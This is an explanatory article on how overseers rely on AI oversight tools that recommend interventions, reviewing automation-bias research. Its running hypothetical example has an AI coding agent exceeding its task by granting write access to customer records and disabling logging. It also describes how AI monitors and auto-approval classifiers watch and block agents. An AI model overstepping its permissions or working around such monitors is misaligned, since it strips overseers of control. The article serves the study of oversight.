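# Oversight tools that recommend interventions, and overseers who defer to them

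## What does a recommending tool do, and what is undue deference?

A recommending tool is software that helps a person oversee another machine by monitoring it, diagnosing what is going wrong and proposing a specific response, often with an estimate of how likely the tool is to be right. Pilots, control-room operators and doctors have used such tools for decades. Undue deference means following a tool's recommendation when properly checking the available evidence would have led to a better decision. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in cockpits and industrial plants. It now also arises in software companies, where AI agents do much of the work and other AI systems monitor them.

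Suppose a company tells an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself, to fix a failed nightly backup. While doing this, the agent changes the access settings on a folder of customer records so that the backup account can write to the folder as well as read it, though a backup normally only needs to read. An oversight tool then shows the engineer on duty this message: "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence."

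The engineer is the overseer, the person who decides whether to step in. The agent is the supervised system, and suspending it or undoing its change is an intervention. The 80% is the tool's stated confidence. The engineer can check the recommendation independently, because the task description, the log of the agent's commands and the company's record of approved changes are all a minute or two away. The time and effort this check takes is the recommendation's verification cost.

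### Four stages of help

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages. A tool could stop at any stage, and the engineer in the example would see something different in each case.

| Stage | What the tool does | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects and displays events | "14:02: agent gave the backup account write access to customer records." |
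| Analysing it | Interprets the events | "This change is probably outside the agent's task (80%)." |
| Selecting an action | Proposes an intervention | "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence." |
| Carrying it out | Intervenes | "Suspended the agent and restored the settings at 14:03." |

All four messages could come from the same detection, but each leaves the engineer with a different job. After the first, the engineer has to notice that write access is odd for a backup. The second points this out, and the engineer has to decide what to do about it. After the third, the engineer only has to agree or disagree, and after the fourth, the engineer can at best notice a mistake and reverse it. The degree of automation is how much of this work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does.

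Each stage also has levels within it. For choosing actions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale, where a machine that suggests one option is at level 4 and one that carries out its suggestion once the person approves is at level 5. Adding a "Do it" button under the message would move the example from 4 to 5. The button would be slightly more convenient, but it would also remove the minute the engineer would have spent opening the settings by hand, when they might have noticed something.

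The 80% is also ambiguous. It is the chance that the agent overstepped its task when it is attached to the diagnosis, but when attached to the recommendation it could be either that same number carried over or the chance that suspending and restoring is the best response available. These two probabilities can differ. The agent may well have overstepped, but restoring the old settings may still be a bad idea if other jobs have already started to depend on the new ones.

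### Following too readily, and not readily enough

The research began with process plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer is there because human judgement isn't good enough, it is hard to see how the operator could tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with automatic control, but a short passage covers computers that advise on the causes of a fault, its relative importance, the actions available and how to carry them out. If the operator merely passes the computer's instructions on to the plant, Bainbridge argued, the designers might as well use a more reliable switch. An engineer who clicks "suspend" on every message is in that position and adds little except delay. Following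 advice also gives the operator no practice in working things out.

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about decision aids, notably in a 1996 book chapter, and their term "automation bias" is still used. It means giving an automated cue more weight than the available evidence warrants. Suppose the engineer opens the record of approved changes and finds that the folder's owner agreed to the write access that morning, because the new backup program leaves a marker file in every folder it copies. The engineer shows automation bias if they then decide, without any reason to think so, that the tool must have detected something the record leaves out.

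Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this line of work, distinguishes two errors that can result:

- A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. Skitka's definition covers people who never verify the automated directive and also people who follow it in spite of contrary information. The engineer who suspends the agent without opening the record makes this error, and so does the engineer who reads the approval and suspends the agent anyway. Either way the backup fails for a second night.
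- An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no warning. Suppose the agent also switched off logging for the folder, and the tool raised no alarm. The entry sits in the command log, where the engineer would have found it on an ordinary read-through, but with no message on the screen the engineer doesn't look.

Omission and commission errors call for different kinds of evidence. People miss things even without a tool, so researchers can attribute an omission to the tool only by comparing people who have it with people who don't. As Skitka notes, a commission error can't happen without an aid to follow, so researchers can't make that comparison.

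Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. After two months in which nine of every ten recommendations proved right, the engineer stops opening the record of approved changes. Whether this is complacency depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. It probably is if one recommendation in ten is wrong and customer records are at stake. If only one in ten thousand were wrong and a mistake took five minutes to repair, skipping the check could be a sensible use of time, so the blame implied by the word "complacency" isn't always deserved.

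*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the two together because earlier researchers had usually treated them separately. They are hard to tell apart from outside, because an engineer who never looked at the approval presses the same button as one who looked and discounted it. To separate them, Skitka ran scenario studies that made the automated and non-automated information equally conspicuous, so that anyone who still sided with the machine could hardly have overlooked the alternative.

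People also reject good advice without good reason. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They wrote that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In the example, suppose the tool has interrupted the engineer a dozen times this week over harmless changes. This time the agent really has overstepped, because nobody approved the write access, but the engineer dismisses the message unread. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard to its effect on human performance. A company that gave one engineer forty agents to watch and counted the tool's messages as oversight could fit this description.

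Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes a real case of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An engineer may think poorly of a tool and still follow it because it is three in the morning and there are six other alerts.

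Appropriate reliance means following the tool's recommendation when, and only when, the evidence available at the time supports it. The engineer spends a minute checking the record, finds no approval and nothing in the task that requires write access, and suspends the agent. If the approval had been there, dismissing the message would have been just as appropriate.

An overseer with a recommending tool can rely on two machines, the tool and the agent being supervised. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as intervening on an AI system's errors while trusting it when it works well, which concerns the supervised system. The overseer has to judge the agent and the tool at once, and siding with one usually means doubting the other. An overseer who defers to the tool overrules the agent, while one who dismisses its recommendation relies on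 the agent. A complaint that overseers "trust AI too much" could therefore mean that they trust the tool too much or, conversely, that they trust the agent too much.

Undue deference is the narrower failure of following the tool when a proper check would have led to a better decision. Following advice that turns out to be wrong doesn't always qualify. If the 80% is accurate, about one such message in five will be mistaken. Suppose the folder's owner approved the change over the phone and nobody wrote it down. If the engineer checks everything there is to check, finds no approval, suspends the agent and breaks the backup, that is bad luck rather than undue deference. To count cases of undue deference, a researcher has to know what evidence the person could have checked and what it pointed to. In Skitka's laboratory task, participants knew that the automated aid was fallible and that their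 gauges were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges was making a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people seldom have a source that reliable. Even the record of approved changes may be out of date.

### What AI oversight tools do now

In Gaube and colleagues' framework, human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision or retraining the system. Technology to support the overseer is optional, and their example is an automated warning when a key measure goes out of bounds. Several tools that AI companies have described work in roughly this way, flagging a problem and leaving the response to people.

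OpenAI has a monitor of this sort that reads the actions and internal reasoning of the coding agents it uses internally. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts a team to investigate. In the example, the engineer might learn up to half an hour after the agent finished that it had made a high-severity unauthorised change. OpenAI also runs an AI reviewer over every code change its staff propose. The reviewer's developers reasoned that people bypass a noisy tool, so to prevent this kind of disuse they accepted somewhat more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

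*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that lets low-risk code changes through automatically and sends high-risk ones to human reviewers. The volume of changes per developer had risen 51% while the reviewers' capacity stayed flat.

Other tools allow or block an action before it happens, so that a person doesn't have to approve it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic built one because users of its coding agent were accepting 93% of permission requests, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Auto mode allows edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading files without further checks. A classifier, itself a language model, judges the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length only about the actions it flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the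 agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. It still misses some actions that go beyond what the user authorised. The default rules block attempts to disable logging, alter the agent's own permissions or modify shared resources that the agent didn't create, so they would probably have blocked the change to the customer folder.

OpenAI's counterpart for its Codex agent is a second agent that approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area in which Codex may act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue.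 After the other three, it stopped and the case went to a person.

Such a tool carries out its own decisions, which puts it at the fourth stage and changes where human error can occur. The engineer isn't asked to act on a recommendation, so there is little room for commission errors. Omission errors can still arise, because if one of the 713 approvals was a mistake, the person responsible has had no warning of it. People get involved again mainly when the agent is repeatedly refused. Anthropic stops the agent and turns to a person after three denials in a row or twenty in total. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex feature, gives the limits as three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can also overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind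 of refusal.

A third kind of tool would propose a remedy to the overseer and attach a probability to it, as in the example. None of the tools described here does that. OpenAI's internal monitor comes close because it reports to people, but it gives them a diagnosis with a severity level, which measures how bad the problem would be, not how likely the diagnosis is to be true. Auto-review's denials include a rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or else stop and ask the user. This is a loose sort of remedy, but it goes to the agent and carries no probability. Combining the two tools' features might not require any new technique. A monitor that already writes "unauthorised change, high severity" could presumably add "suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence".

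## Is a recommended remedy riskier than a diagnosis when the tool is wrong?

With that extra sentence, the engineer would not have to choose a response. This may be a problem when the tool is wrong, because the engineer might have opened the record of approved changes while choosing.

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by giving some people an aid that only describes a problem and others an aid that also recommends a response, and letting both aids make mistakes. Wrong advice of either kind usually leaves people worse off than no advice. There is weaker evidence, from a handful of experiments, that a wrong recommendation does more damage than a wrong diagnosis.

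### Pilots flying in ice

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Ice on either can cause a stall, but the recovery from a tailplane stall is roughly the opposite of the recovery from a wing stall, so a pilot who confuses the two can make things worse. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on looking for ice, though a pilot can't always see the tailplane.

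In an experiment published in 2001, Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator that reproduced the shaking ice causes in the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice, and four no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

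Pilots did better with either display than with none when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information harmed performance more on the command display than on the status display, and more when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, combine the two displays and report stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes the decline mainly to pilots who followed the display despite feeling movements that contradicted it. These pilots deferred unduly, because evidence against the display was available in the cockpit.

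Given these stall rates, if the aid is right 70% of the time, pilots will stall in about 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39% of cases, compared with 30% without any aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This assumes that pilots would treat a more reliable aid the same way, and they might well check it less.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work. But Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once, for example to a stall, even if the response is sometimes wrong. They favour a status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Icing close to the ground can demand an immediate response and also make a wrong one very dangerous, so this advice doesn't settle which display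 a cockpit should have.

It is also unclear whether the command display showed the location of the ice. Manzey and colleagues describe it as giving both the location and a recommendation. According to Bragg and colleagues, pilots with the status display received the location and those with the command display received the response. If the second description is right, the command group received a remedy without a diagnosis, and some of the extra harm could come from the missing diagnosis. The oversight equivalent would be a message that says "suspend the agent" without giving a reason.

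Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in military command-and-control decisions. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, they compared one aid that organised information with three that supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four aids improved performance when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, people decided less accurately than they did without help. The loss was greatest with the aid that named a single best option. This suggests that how an aid makes a recommendation matters, as well as whether it makes one, since a list of options gives a person something to compare.

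### Planning a route around a storm

A suggested plan can also change what people look at before they decide. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning program. Ten pilots could only sketch their own routes, for which the program calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the program for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both tools, and the program also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. All 30 had access to the same weather data.

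The researchers deliberately included a flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, for which the program made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who saw one automatically. These results are in the direction expected if suggestions mislead people, but with groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as large as one against four about 30% of the time.

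The pilots who took the bad route hadn't accepted it blindly. Nine of the ten who saw an automatic suggestion worked out at least two different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Some rejected a detour to the west because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, then fell back on the program's eastern route without examining the storms around it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

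The evidence of influence is stronger in an easier case, where the program suggested a reasonable route that passed close to the north of a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took this route, but only two of the ten sketching pilots did, and six of the ten stayed farther from the storm. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. Layton and colleagues explain it by how the sketching pilots had to work. These pilots built the route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the turning point, saw how near the storm was and began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

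Sketching had drawbacks too. In another case the northern route was clearly better because of the wind, and 19 of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the winds.

### Three aids for a life-support system

Manzey and colleagues compared diagnosing, recommending and acting most directly. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range automatically, but it could develop nine kinds of fault. When an alarm came on, the student had to find the cause and choose the right repair from a menu. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student had to control the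 affected part of the system by hand. A wrong repair left the fault in place.

Students had to click on a reading to see it, and it then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to diagnose most faults. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking a diagnosis took time away from these tasks.

The researchers trained everyone on the first day and then assigned the students at random to four groups of fourteen. One group did everything by hand. The other three each had a different aid:

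- The diagnosing aid named the fault.
- The recommending aid named the fault and listed the actions to take.
- The acting aid also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them.

The experiment on the second day had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in block 1, which gave the researchers a baseline. The groups with aids used them in blocks 2 to 4, then worked by hand again in block 5. The aids diagnosed all 18 regular faults in blocks 2 to 4 correctly, but all three misdiagnosed an additional fault at the end of block 4. The researchers had warned the students that the aids weren't perfect and had told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

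While the aids were right, students who used them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for students working by hand. The table gives the average times for this period and the number of students who accepted the aids' one wrong diagnosis.

| Aid | Time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
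| Recommending | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Acting | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed the additional fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 got it wrong. The researchers had expected more of these commission errors with a higher degree of automation, but found no significant difference. The recommending aid misled one more student than the diagnosing aid, and the acting aid misled the fewest.

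With 14 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The task was also unlikely to produce a large one, because once a student believed the diagnosis, choosing the repair was nearly automatic, so the recommending aid saved little thinking. Each student also saw only one wrong diagnosis, after a long run of correct ones, whereas the icing displays were wrong three times in ten.

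Students who used the acting aid also spent less time checking than those with the diagnosing aid. For the most complicated faults, a full check meant intervening in the system to tell two possible causes apart, and they tended to skip that step. When they went back to working by hand in block 5, they controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had in block 1, while the students from the other two groups had improved considerably. Manzey and colleagues regard this as fairly weak evidence of harm. Any harm arose when the aid started carrying out the actions, as the students with the recommending aid showed no such decline.

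### What eighteen experiments show together

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured very different things, and few had published effect sizes that the researchers could average. They therefore ranked the aids within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did with them, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

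Kendall's tau, the rank correlation they used, compares the aids two at a time. It is +1 if the aid with more automation comes out higher in every pair, −1 if it comes out lower in every pair, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. For the students' performance in block 5 of the life-support experiment, the diagnosing and recommending aids tie and the acting aid comes last. The aid with more automation therefore does worse in two of the three pairs and ties in the third, which gives a tau of −0.82 after the usual adjustment for ties.

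A rank correlation doesn't measure how large a difference is. The researchers also counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect in a small experiment could easily be recorded as zero.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
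| Main task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Side tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Side tasks after the automation broke down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The researchers counted commission errors as a sign of poor situation awareness, since people who follow wrong advice have evidently not noticed that it is wrong. On average, people with more automation performed better while it worked and worse when it failed and they had to work by hand. But results often differed between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

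Onnasch and colleagues then looked for a point at which the drawbacks increase. They singled out six experiments whose aids fell on both sides of the line between analysing information (a diagnosis) and selecting an action (a recommendation). In these six, the degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with performance while the automation worked, and at −0.90 with performance by hand after a breakdown. They called the line a critical boundary. Their explanation was that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better, and so cope better when the automation fails.

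The −0.90 correlation is much less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. These were the life-support experiment (−0.82) and an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) (−1). In the life-support experiment, the whole negative correlation comes from the acting aid, which lies beyond the supposed boundary. Going from diagnosing to recommending made no significant difference.

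A breakdown also differs from a wrong recommendation because the person knows the aid is gone, whereas a wrong recommendation looks like all the others. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment was one of the six, but the meta-analysis used only its result for routine performance, where more automation helped. The stalls that followed wrong information did not affect the −0.90. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of what an engineer would do with a wrong message from a tool that otherwise seems to be working.

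### Objections to degrees of automation

Lorenz, Di Nocera, Röttger and Parasuraman (2002) had earlier found a case in which more automation seemed to make people more careful. Using essentially the same life-support task, they compared an aid that diagnosed and recommended with one that also acted unless the person vetoed it. People who used the aid that acted spent more time checking its diagnoses, and they managed better by hand when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues think this result is hard to interpret, because the veto's fixed time limit put the groups under different time pressure and because practice had a strong effect. Both aids made recommendations, so the comparison doesn't test the difference between diagnosing a fault and recommending a remedy.

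Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex industrial control rooms, raise a broader objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubt that the degree of automation predicts much in complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who weren't students, and one of those four had military personnel do a task outside their expertise. They added to these four an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator.

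The five experiments show no consistent pattern. With more automation, routine performance was better in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, worse in one other, and not significantly different in the remaining three. In the nuclear experiment, situation awareness improved as the researchers automated more of the operators' procedures.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that degrees of automation may be a useful guide for simple work that students can learn in a few hours. They also give examples of practitioners who tried the idea and gave it up. Several airlines, for instance, wrote policies that defined a fixed hierarchy of automation levels, but later revised the policies because pilots combine the autoflight system's features in ways that don't form a hierarchy. Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who, by their account, also regards the evidence as inconsistent but wants to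 refine the levels and keep using them until there is something better.

They are right that the evidence on experts is thin, but that doesn't make recommendations safe. A zero in their comparison may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect a difference. They also took most of their figures from the meta-analysis, so, like the meta-analysis, they left out how Sarter and Schroeder's pilots performed when the display was wrong. Those results are the most direct evidence on experts who receive wrong advice.

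### Trauma doctors with and without recommendations

A more recent experiment with experts was more favourable to recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 clinicians trained in trauma care, nearly all of them doctors. In each of 12 simulated cases, the clinicians decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether the patient needed neurosurgery. A voice read out the findings for about a minute and a half, which left 30 seconds to answer.

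In three of the cases the clinicians had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice read them out, and it highlighted any that were abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

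The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Information alone gave no significant improvement over no support. The difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so these results don't show that adding recommendations works better than giving information alone.

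The clinicians' responses to the wrong recommendations are more relevant here. Clinicians were due to see a wrong recommendation on 102 occasions, but on 31 of these they answered and moved on before it appeared. On the other 71 occasions, 36 final answers went against the recommendation, 34 agreed with it, and one clinician ran out of time. Of the 34 answers that agreed, 26 were the same wrong answer the clinician had given before seeing the recommendation, six were first answers, and only two replaced a right answer. So the recommendation can have produced at most eight of the 34 wrong answers, although it may also have discouraged some clinicians from reconsidering the other 26.

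Correct recommendations didn't change many answers either, with fifteen going from wrong to right after one appeared. Of the final answers that clinicians gave before the voice had finished, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information only, although the displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because an early wrong answer that a clinician later corrected no longer counts as early. There were too few corrections to explain the whole gap, so the recommendations probably didn't cause all of the improvement.

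Mastrianni and colleagues tested wrong recommendations but kept the information accurate, so they couldn't compare the harm from a wrong recommendation with the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Their recommendations also came late, when most of the clinicians had made up their minds. The researchers expect earlier recommendations to influence decisions more, presumably including wrong ones.

### How firm is the boundary?

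A wrong recommendation is probably somewhat more dangerous than a wrong diagnosis in some tasks, and about equally dangerous in others. The experiments on icing and on command decisions support the idea that wrong recommendations are more dangerous, but the life-support experiment doesn't, and none of the three is large enough to settle the question.

How much thinking the recommendation replaces might explain the difference, though none of these experiments tested this. In the life-support system, the diagnosis more or less determined the repair. A pilot with a status display still had to choose a recovery, and could feel the aircraft shaking while doing so.

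The engineer's situation is probably closer to the pilot's. Given the diagnosis "This change is probably outside the agent's task," the engineer still has to choose between suspending the agent, asking the folder's owner and letting the backup finish, and asking the owner would reveal the approval. An engineer who is told "Suspend the agent and restore the settings" could easily do so without asking. With a few minutes to spare, the engineer is probably better off with the diagnosis alone. But if the agent seems to be copying customer records to an outside server, a recommendation to suspend it at once may well be worth the risk, since a mistaken suspension would only cause one more failed backup.

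## How often do people follow wrong recommendations, and why?

In experiments, the share of people who follow a wrong recommendation ranges from about one in eight to nearly all. Some of this range reflects real differences between tasks and people, but much of it depends on what the researchers count. Someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have reached the same wrong answer alone. To find out how much the tool contributed, researchers need to compare that person's answer with those of people who had no recommendation, or with the answer they gave before seeing it.

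### When the right answer is on the same screen

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with a monitoring aid. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. The second showed a map, and the third showed a set of gauges. The fourth was for the aid's announcements of events and its instructions on which button to press.

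Each student faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marked point on the map. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others, and the students knew that only the aid could be wrong.

According to Skitka's NASA report, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid also failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it.

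These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing afterwards that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered this question after the flights, so they may have been trying to explain their own behaviour.

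The aid was still useful overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid got 83 right and students without it got 72. That gain of eleven outweighed the about six correct responses that students with the aid lost when it was wrong or silent. The paper's abstract describes students without the aid as outperforming those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of all 100.

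Skitka's group ran a similar test with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. They followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference.

Professional pilots can also act on false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that this message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

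### How many errors the advice adds

Since the students could read the right answer off a gauge, they would rarely have made these mistakes without the aid. Medical cases are harder, and clinicians get many of them wrong even without an aid.

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed the research on automation bias and pooled four medical studies that had a comparison group without the computer's advice. In three of them, clinicians interpreted electrocardiograms with or without a computer's reading. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders. Wrong decisions were 1.26 times as likely with the wrong computer output as without it (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

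When the counts from the four studies are pooled, clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time with the bad advice and 42% of the time without it, so the advice added about 12 errors per 100 decisions. The 54% figure alone overstates the effect of the advice, because most of the clinicians who erred with it would probably have made the same mistake anyway.

Researchers can also count how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a tool. Goddard considers this the clearest sign of automation bias, and found four studies in which it happened in 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the lowest figure, twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. These percentages include cases in which the tool was right, so the rate for wrong advice would be higher. The 11% comes from a study of reference sources that doctors chose, which isn't quite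 the same as receiving a recommendation.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The effect looks much larger in a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

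| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

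Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, but the study does not show how much of that difference wrong advice caused. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the radiologists' unaided accuracy was not measured. Correct suggestions probably improved some of their ratings, in which case part of the difference is the loss of that help. The wrong suggestions may also have come with harder mammograms.

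The simulated AI's error rate is another problem, since a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. At that rate, inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time overall. If the tool were wrong in one case out of 20 and they used it the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time. But they might well use it differently, so the experiment could overstate or understate how often radiologists would follow a real tool's rarer mistakes. People who often see wrong suggestions can become wary, and people with a more reliable tool may stop checking.

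Made-up mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Goddard describes a study of computer-aided detection that found no automation bias, apparently because the computer's false targets looked different from the ones that fool people.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, in which real AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If those radiologists had any automation bias, it didn't cancel the benefit.

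A smaller experiment includes the comparison missing from the mammography one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 18 and 14. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings either way, but that result comes from very few people.

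### Doctors with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Both groups could ignore the recommendations and use other resources.

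Expert graders gave diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% among the doctors who received sound recommendations and 73.3% among those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Half of the cases in the second group had no errors, so the loss on the flawed cases was presumably larger than these averages. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so, as with the mammograms, some of the gap may be help that the doctors missed out on. Measuring how much would have required a third group without any recommendations. The trial does show that wrong recommendations could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of training.

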